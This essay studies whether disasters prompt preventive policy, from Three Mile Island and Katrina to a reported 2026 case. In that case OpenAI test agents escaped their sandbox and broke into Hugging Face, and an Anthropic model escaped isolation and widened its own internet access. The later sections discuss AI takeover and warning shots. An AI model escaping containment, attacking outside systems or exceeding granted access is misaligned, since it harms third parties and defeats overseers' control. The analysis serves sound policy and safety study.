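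A disaster may also have played a part in the influenza case. President Bush announced his plan in November 2005, two months after Hurricane Katrina, when critics were attacking his administration for being unprepared. A disaster in one field may briefly make politicians more willing to prepare for disasters in others.

A plan still needs money after it is announced. In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo told Murphy that the public expects officials to ward off threats but legislators leave them without the means to prepare. Early action that depends on yearly budgets can therefore weaken even if nobody decides to abandon it.

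### Learning from small failures

People would not need disasters to prompt them to build defences if they learned enough from smaller failures. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments shut off the emergency cooling. They noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to send clearer instructions to other plants with the same design. The company still had not done so eighteen months later, when almost the same sequence of events partly melted the reactor at Three Mile Island.

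American aviation created its system for passing on such lessons only after a crash. On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

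The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that crews report within ten days. The system has collected about two million reports. Airline flying has become far safer over the same period, though better aircraft, training and navigation also contributed.

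Reports of a danger are not always enough to make people act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since October 2021, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA had this data but closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

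### Simulated disasters

An exercise can show people a failure without causing one. In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Louisiana for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which a strong simulated storm flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. They worked on plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, and they knew that many residents had no car. The federal emergency agency then postponed follow-up meetings for lack of money. When Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, rescuers used parts of the unfinished plans, but thousands of people had no transport out.

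A real near miss in the same city had more effect on one part of the problem. In September 2004 hundreds of thousands of people fled Hurricane Ivan and sat in traffic for hours before the storm turned towards Alabama. The state then redesigned its plan for using both sides of the motorways, and more than a million people left the region fairly smoothly before Katrina. Officials could change traffic rules cheaply, and many voters had been stuck in the traffic. Transport for people without cars would have cost more, and fewer voters had experienced the lack of it.

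Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise that ended in August 2019, simulated an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants could not agree which agency was in charge, and they expected shortages of masks and other equipment. A draft report described these problems in October, two months before the first known COVID-19 cases. That was too little time to rebuild a stockpile, so the exercise is a weak test of whether the government would have acted. Britain had more time after Exercise Cygnus showed in 2016 that the country was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic, but many of the weaknesses remained in 2020.

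These exercises are famous because disasters followed them, so they have the same selection problem as ignored warnings. A less famous exercise went better. In December 2019 South Korean health officials rehearsed their response to an unknown coronavirus from China, and they later said this had helped them develop tests quickly. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February 2020. But it was also drawing on a real outbreak in 2015, when an earlier coronavirus killed 38 people there and the government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency.

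### The cases side by side

The table applies the five conditions to these cases. For measures within one country, "aligned interests" means that no powerful group stood in the way.

| Case | Warning | Event | Action | Conditions that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Partial meltdown, 1979 | Domestic reform, no treaty | Institution, clear cause |
| Chernobyl | Control-rod flaw seen in tests, 1983 | Explosion, 1986 | Two conventions in five months | All five |
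| Fukushima | Tsunami estimate, 2008 | Three meltdowns, 2011 | National measures, non-binding plan | Institution, clear cause, some ready solutions |
| Ozone layer | Theory, 1974 | Hole reported, 1985 | Treaty, 1987, later strengthened | Institution, cross-border harm; interests and solutions in part |
| Large asteroids | Impact research, 1980s | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | Survey goal, 1998 | All five, though the harm was only potential |
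| Swine influenza | Fort Dix, 1976 | No epidemic | Mass vaccination | Institution, ready solution, aligned interests |
| Aviation reporting | United near miss, 1974 | TWA 514, 1974 | Confidential reports, 1976 | Institution, clear cause, ready solution, aligned interests |
| Hurricane Pam | Exercise, 2004 | Katrina, 2005 | Unfinished plans | Institution, clear cause |
| Crimson Contagion | Exercise, 2019 | COVID-19 | Little before the pandemic | Institution, cross-border harm |

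An institution existed in every case, including those where little happened. Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had agreed what caused the ozone hole. Of the conditions, aligned interests match the outcomes most closely, which fits the comparison of DeLeo's three cases. But hindsight can also distort this condition the most, because once parties have agreed, their interests look compatible. In 1986 an observer would have seen European governments defending their CFC producers, an industry without proven substitutes, and a theory that measurements had not yet confirmed. Benedick recalls that few gamblers would have bet on the talks succeeding.

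## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of the pattern

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data that developers share. Historians usually choose which disasters to study after learning whether a law followed. Nobody knows yet whether one will follow this incident, which makes it a fairer test of the pattern.

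### The breach and the other incidents

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards used in its commercial products because it expected the models to stay inside an isolated test environment. Hundreds of agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get information to help them complete the test. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours and downloaded source code. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it the week before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

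By 26 May, eight weeks before the disclosure, a team at OpenAI had noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI conceded in August that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". The case resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, where people inside the industry saw a near miss and did too little in response.

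The breach turned out to be the worst of a series. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Newspapers reported that these included the US departments of Commerce and Education. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

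Other companies had seen similar behaviour. Earlier in the year a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, urged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that the model succeeded and then gave itself much wider internet access than the task needed.

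### Does it fit Birkland's definition?

The breach has all five features of a potential focusing event, though some only weakly. It was sudden, at least for outsiders. It was rare enough for OpenAI to call it "unprecedented", but the company expected such incidents to become more common, in which case each new one may attract less attention. The actual harm was modest, but Birkland's definition also covers events that reveal possible future harm. The harm fell on a definable group, Hugging Face and the developers who rely on it. Officials seem to have learned of OpenAI's role at about the same time as the public.

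The incident then became a focusing event in the full sense, because members of Congress cited it in letters and held a hearing on it. But it did not stop anyone from buying petrol or paying for a prescription. Earlier cyberattacks that also left everyday purchases undisturbed, such as SolarWinds, led to slow and limited responses, so we expect the same here.

### What followed

The table lists the main responses up to the end of November. It counts a bill as attention until Congress passes it.

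| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Attention |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | Voluntary measure |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Attention |
| 16 September | Ten House members from both parties ask their leaders for legislation | Attention |
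| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | Voluntary measure |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord on AI safety | Voluntary measure |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Attention |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress, with AI among the election issues | Attention |
| 19 November | House members launch an AI safety caucus, and three release an outline of another bill | Attention |

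None of these is a binding law. The quickest protection came from OpenAI, which could act on its own authority. It isolated its research systems from the internet more strictly and monitored its most capable models more closely. A Russian news report, Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, gives OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

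These measures did not work at once. The September pause began because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

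The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. At the hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

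The two July bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

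### What was in force by December

By 1 December, 133 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed neither bill. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in areas such as audits and incident reports. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Much the same dispute over whether federal law should displace stricter state laws held up the oil-spill bills for years.

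The binding rules that existed came from the states and predated the breach. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most capable models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

Congress acted faster after the attacks of 2001, when a new aviation law took 69 days. But the Oil Pollution Act took nearly seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, so Congress's failure to act in the first nineteen weeks after the 2026 incidents is only weak evidence that it won't. Birkland tracked the agenda for two years after each event he studied.

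However, the National Law Review points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding AI safety rules, can veto whatever passes. It says comprehensive legislation may not pass "absent a major AI incident". In making this forecast, it assumes that the Hugging Face breach was not major enough and that Congress will wait for something worse.

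No official had an emergency power like the one that let the TSA regulate pipelines three weeks after the Colonial attack, and the closest substitute was export law. According to the Hungarian site Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Lieu said the Commerce Department had used it to delay the public release of two powerful Anthropic models. But Business Standard reports that the government only considered limiting foreign access to the models and decided against it after Anthropic added safeguards. On either account, the power was meant for controlling exports and would do little about an accident inside an American laboratory.

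### What the breach caused

The breach influenced the bill less than the dates suggest. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably started writing it earlier. The text also suggests that they didn't write it from scratch in response to the breach, because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) observes, it might not cover the incident that its sponsors cite. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, and the model that did most of the work was unreleased.

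The FRONTIER Act is a clearer case. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June, seven weeks before the disclosure. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) shows that the draft already included audits twice a year and required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. According to lawyers cited in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft's rules for large developers drew on laws that California, New York and Illinois had already developed. The states had acted on forecasts, and the breach became an argument for proposals that already existed, as Kingdon's account predicts.

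Congressional attention peaked in September rather than July. By then OpenAI had published a detailed report on the breach, and on 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Hawley opened his inquiry two days later. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were responding partly to Coxon. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Because the breach was only one of several events pushing Congress to act, it is impossible to say what Congress would have done after the breach alone.

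Public opinion does not seem to have moved much either. In a survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so they can't measure the change precisely, but they give no sign that the breach changed the minds of many people who had been content with the existing rules.

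The November elections are even harder to interpret. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined fear of dangerous AI with anger about data centres, which use a lot of land, water and electricity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Someone who voted against a data centre may have no view on whether companies should report escaped agents. The change of party control could still lead to an AI safety law, but the breach would be only part of the cause.

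The effect on OpenAI is much easier to establish. The company said why it had paused training, and it changed the systems that had failed. Like Microsoft after the worms of 2001, it was a single organisation and could act on what it had learned without assembling a majority.

### Warning shot or break-in?

Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to their leaders on 16 September asking Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", Common Dreams reported. On this view, the incident matters because of what more capable agents could do to a power grid or a bank.

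Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough to govern AI, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). His view carries some weight because his company was the victim of the attack. But Hugging Face also has an interest in avoiding new rules, which might restrict the openly available models it distributes.

Breaking into a computer is already illegal, so Delangue is right that such attacks are not outside the law. But the main American hacking statute punishes people who gain access intentionally, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff intended this. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would address this gap by making developers liable when AI systems cause harm in ways that would be unlawful for a person. Hawley wants to treat AI developers like manufacturers of faulty products. Liability would also make companies pay for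 carelessness without officials having to specify each precaution, but it works only if a victim can prove what happened and the company can afford to pay for the damage.

Researchers disagree about the cause as well. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, cautioned against the phrase "going rogue", because people had chosen to relax the safeguards. OpenAI first treated the breach as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning methods that their developers had not approved. Some of the other incidents involved models doing ordinary research tasks, which suggests that the behaviour was not limited to models told to hack. Relaxed safeguards may therefore not be the whole explanation, and better isolation of hacking tests may not solve most of the problem.

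Proposals multiplied after the breach, as Birkland's revised theory predicts. Lieu wanted shutdown powers, Hawley wanted liability, and METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the companies. Most of these positions did not depend on the details of the breach. The House members who called it a warning shot may still prove right about the danger, but so far the breach has not persuaded the officials who could block a law.

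### Measures taken in advance

Some protective measures in 2026 were responses to forecasts rather than to damage. Anthropic at first limited the release of Mythos because of what it could do in a cyberattack. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely only after weeks of talks with government officials about misuse. Both decisions came before the public knew of the Hugging Face breach.

A related measure is early access for defenders. A developer lets people who protect computer systems use a powerful model before the public can, or with fewer restrictions, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. If defenders get a ten-week lead, a company that needs six weeks to repair its systems will be ready in time, but one that needs twenty will not. Companies outside the programme get no extra time.

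Hugging Face discovered that second limit during the breach. It tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their cybersecurity restrictions blocked the requests. SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026) reports that the company turned to an openly available Chinese model instead. Delangue and his chief science officer argued that defenders need broad access to such tools. Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI then promised to add Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme. The programme was an anticipatory measure, but OpenAI offered it to Hugging Face only after the attack. Broader access would have helped sooner, but each additional user makes it more likely that an attacker will also gain access.

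A flaw also has to be fixed after it is found, and the fix has to be installed. While testing its own defences, OpenAI discovered a weakness in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. Every organisation that uses Brotli must then install the update, and some may delay. The Slammer worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier.

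Congress also made modest preparations. The new House caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group that assesses the causes of AI failures and advises other members. House Democratic committee leaders also asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies have no legal duty to comply, but the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas after January.

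### What should count as an incident

A reporting rule helps only if its definition covers the events that matter. SB 53 and the June draft both set the threshold for catastrophic harm or risk at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that.

Ortega proposed a broader definition in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. If an amateur used the model to carry one out, or came close, the developer would have to tell a government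 agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their defences.

This would catch near misses, which a threshold based on deaths or damage cannot. But Ortega's scheme covers publicly released systems, so it would have missed an unreleased model unless the government extended it to a company's internal use, as he says it could. It also depends on how well the developer wrote its case, because an event can only weaken claims that the case makes.

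In April 2026, three months before the breach, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used real incidents to test eight criteria for deciding which incidents a government should raise with other countries. The criteria form a sequence of questions, including whether AI helped cause the event, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether the event was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness. Three kinds of event lead to escalation even if no harm has occurred: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control.

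They applied the criteria to ten cases.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate to international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage, mass production of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert other governments | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents, an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
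| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting, violent chats that a company allegedly failed to report before a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for severe events with a clear beginning and a clear AI role, such as the espionage, and poorly for harm that builds up gradually. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. One image might rank as moderate harm, so a rule that assesses each incident separately would never trigger escalation. Gomez and colleagues found this weakness in both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. They recommend grouping incidents with a common cause, as European financial rules already do for computer failures.

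The results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The deepfakes and the psychological harm count as escalations because the researchers judged their combined severity to be at least 4 out of 5. But against the scale's numerical descriptions, neither scored above 3 in any single category, and the scale had no rule for combining them. A stricter assessor might have escalated only three of the ten cases. The sample is also small, and the researchers were judging criteria they had designed themselves.

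Laws that wait for confirmed harm have a second weakness. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. SB 53 makes one main exception to waiting for harm, for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require governments to report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox.

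Some harms never become events. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators should watch for unusual changes in such figures, much as banks monitor fraud losses. If a company with 700 million weekly users had a normal rate of 0.07%, or 490,000 people, a regulator might require a report when the rate reached 0.1%, or 700,000. Such a threshold would give what Kingdon calls an indicator some of the force of an event. Regulators would first need to agree on definitions and collect enough data to know the normal rate.

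Under these criteria, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been escalated immediately as a loss of control. The escapes that OpenAI noticed in May might have been escalated too, or at least have led to an alert as near misses. Officials would then have known about the problem weeks before the breach. But usually only the developer can see such an event, and it has the least reason to report it. A low threshold would also produce many reports. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations, and the FAA had thousands of reports of close encounters near Reagan airport before the collision there.

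## Whether a fast takeoff would allow a survivable disaster

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the attacks of 2001 and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, plenty of people were left to pass laws and build defences. An AI disaster might leave nobody in that position. The argument runs as follows:

1. Societies usually harden themselves against a hazard only after it has done visible harm.
2. Once an AI system, or whoever controls it, has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody else can stop it.
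3. A fast takeoff could produce that advantage before any smaller AI disaster has happened.
4. People would then have no disaster to learn from until it was too late to build defences.

Governments sometimes act before a disaster, as they did on CFCs and asteroids, so the lack of a survivable AI disaster would make defences less likely but wouldn't rule them out. People disagree mostly about whether AI could become capable of causing an unsurvivable disaster without causing a smaller one first, and about whether a smaller one would lead governments to build defences.

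### Why trial and error might fail

In *Existential Risks* (2002), an early general statement of the problem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between endurable disasters, from which the victims can recover, and terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple them. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable for humanity. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it can achieve.

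People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and nuclear power by making mistakes and correcting them. Bostrom wrote that with an existential risk, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the threat and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it. The same would be true if a government or company used AI to seize permanent control without killing anyone, because people could no longer pass laws that bound the new rulers, even if they remembered every warning.

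Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is. Nobody can learn from the final disaster, but people may be able to learn from lesser ones of the same kind. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013 was survivable, for example, though a much larger asteroid could end civilisation. To reach the conclusion about AI, we also need a reason to think that lesser AI disasters won't happen or won't teach people enough.

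Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." They reason that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. A useful warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system.

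They also doubt that harm grows in proportion to ability. Primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the Moon, and an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence need not destroy a tenth of the planet. Ozone loss over Antarctica had a threshold of this kind, since chlorine there tripled with no visible effect before the ozone collapsed.

The claim that a superintelligence would not fail to escape is nearly true by definition, because we would hesitate to call a system superintelligent if its escape attempts kept failing. But we still don't know how long people will live with weaker systems whose attempts do fail. That period could last many years in a slow takeoff and a few days in a fast one.

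### Three questions about a warning

The usual reply is that weaker systems will cause smaller disasters first. The events of 2026 partly support this. The models that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and the breach alarmed some members of Congress. It now seems likely that people will get at least some warning.

But a warning must also come early enough, and people must respond to it in the right way. In 2026, researchers who favour halting the development of superintelligence proposed eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The table groups them by the question each helps to answer.

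| Question | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Will a warning come? | The event is likely to happen |
| Will it come in time? | It happens while people can still prevent the worst |
| Will it produce the right response? | It makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and surprises people; they blame AI for it; they turn against further AI development; and a policy with well-placed advocates is ready |

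Several of these overlap with Birkland's definition of a focusing event and Kingdon's account of policy windows. The requirement that people turn against AI development is different, because it assumes that restraining AI is the right response. Someone who thinks better AI is the best defence would count a rush to build defensive systems as a success.

The researchers applied their criteria to several possible disasters. A pandemic created with AI's help would be sudden and terrifying, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The company whose model was used might not have kept a record of the conversation. A severe pandemic could also occupy governments for years while AI development continued.

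A cyberattack on a power grid or water supply would be easier to link to AI, since attackers already use AI agents. But people expect such attacks and could get used to them as they gradually worsen. Something similar has happened with armed robots. Footage of machines hunting people would once have seemed frightening, yet when Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, it caused no worldwide alarm. Many people in Ukraine value the robots because they spare soldiers' lives.

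The researchers concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. But they were making informed guesses about events that haven't happened, and they considered each disaster separately. O'Donovan's research on repeated events suggests that several partial warnings could together produce an adequate response, even if no single one would.

### Learning the wrong lesson

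Even when AI causes a disaster, people may not realise it at first. If an AI system managing intensive-care equipment let patients die to reduce costs, each hospital might suspect a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators connected the deaths, the public might have lost interest. A permanent investigating body, like those for air accidents, would make this less likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could also identify AI as the cause and still draw the wrong conclusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build a better system for fighting pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say the AI should have been clever enough to notice.

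Their main historical example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many people suspected that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, and that possibility alone might have been reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States was moving towards ending public funding for it. This precedent is discouraging, but because the pandemic's origin remained in dispute, it doesn't show how people respond when they know the cause of a disaster.

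A mistaken lesson can also lead to more protection. The government bought bomb detectors after the crash of TWA 800, which was not caused by a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the 2001 attacks as a reason to do so. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI accident as a reason to ban superintelligence, but only if some of them already wanted to.

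Engineers need to learn what caused a disaster, which is different from what voters and politicians learn from it. A fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring, and six of the seven later Apollo missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers can't find the faulty part in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

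OpenAI's repairs in 2026 partly support this. The company could fix configuration errors and isolate its models more strictly, because engineers understand networks. It is much less clear that anyone knows how to remove whatever led the models to break out. Better isolation is still useful, but if a warning leads only to better isolation, that may not be enough against a more capable system.

### A race that a warning does not slow

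Developers might understand a warning and still carry on because they fear losing to a rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models this problem mathematically, with two players, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy an AI that can outperform people at all intellectual work.

Deploying it costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

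Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

This threshold does not contain *D*, so the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to who wants to go first.

For example, suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets none of the prize. Each player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Between those figures, both players want to deploy first even though the leader's expected value is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

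Suppose a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000. The prize needed to make deployment worthwhile rises to 2,512.5, but each player still prefers leading to following whenever the prize is above 12.5, so the warning doesn't slow the race.

A greater loss from catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player trusts its own AI more than its rival's. A player who thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 79% believes that going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, that reduction is worth 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. If the loss would be 10,000, it is worth 100.

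These results depend on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway, so waiting protects nobody. If both could wait, each would compare deployment with no deployment at all, and would count the full harm of a catastrophe against deploying. The winner-takes-all prize adds to the pressure to deploy, because a follower gets nothing and so has little reason to wait.

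Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first, so a warning that raised both players' estimates of that harm could make restraint possible. Which model fits better depends largely on whether rivals can make an agreement and check that the other side is keeping it.

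A warning can also work in Tan's model if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could make a developer deposit money that it would forfeit for deploying an AI without a safety certificate, or they could guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example, removing the incentive to deploy too early would take a deposit of 2,000, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, or a guaranteed share of about 49%. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller one would still help.

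Events in the autumn of 2026 are slight evidence against the bleakest reading. OpenAI paused some of its training, and the heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei's call for slower development. We would expect neither in a race where holding back never makes sense. But a company gives up little by pausing for 11 days when no rival is about to win, and the model concerns the final decision to deploy, which nobody has yet faced.

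### Acting without a disaster

A more hopeful argument, also from 2026, is that people may act without a disaster first. Politicians could wait for the first big oil spill or blackout because it was unlikely to kill them. If the first serious AI failure could kill everyone, waiting would risk their own lives, so they might treat the danger more like a possible war. On this view, most people have either not paid attention to the danger or not understood it, and that can change without anybody dying. Job losses could also turn voters against AI before it causes a catastrophe.

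If politicians came to believe this, some of the usual obstacles to prevention would disappear. In Gailmard and Patty's model, honest politicians neglect prevention because they fear that voters will suspect their motives. A politician who expects to die in the disaster has good reason to risk that suspicion.

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent. Governments grasped what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, so officials can evidently take a theoretical danger seriously. But the American government responded by building the bomb, partly because it feared that Germany would do so first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on terms and built thousands more weapons. This looks more like Tan's race than successful prevention.

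The argument also requires people to believe the warning, which is hard when experts give very different odds of an AI catastrophe and President Trump has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Some supporters of early action suggest using detailed fictional scenarios, films or games as a substitute for experiencing a disaster. The Hurricane Pam exercise showed that a simulation can produce useful plans, but that officials may not pay to finish them.

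About two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation of AI, so persuading the public may matter less than persuading the few people who can block a law. This makes early action easier in one respect, because advocates don't need to frighten a whole country, but a handful of sceptics can still prevent it.

### How much time a warning would leave

A warning helps only if there is enough time before the decisive event for people to detect what has happened, somebody with authority to decide on a response, and others to install it. If these steps take 8, 10 and 14 weeks, one after another, a warning that comes 30 weeks before the event is two weeks too late.

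Past lags give a rough idea of how quickly governments can respond to a disaster, although they don't all measure the same thing. The TSA's reporting order for pipelines took effect three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the 2001 aviation security law was signed 69 days after the September 11 attacks, and grid standards became enforceable 46 months after the 2003 blackout.

The table compares these lags with takeoffs of three lengths, on the assumption that the warning comes halfway through.

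| Length of takeoff | Time left | Reporting order (3 weeks) | Law signed (69 days) | Enforceable standards (46 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 6 months | 3 months | In time | In time, with three weeks left to install anything | Too late |
| 5 years | 30 months | In time | In time | Too late |

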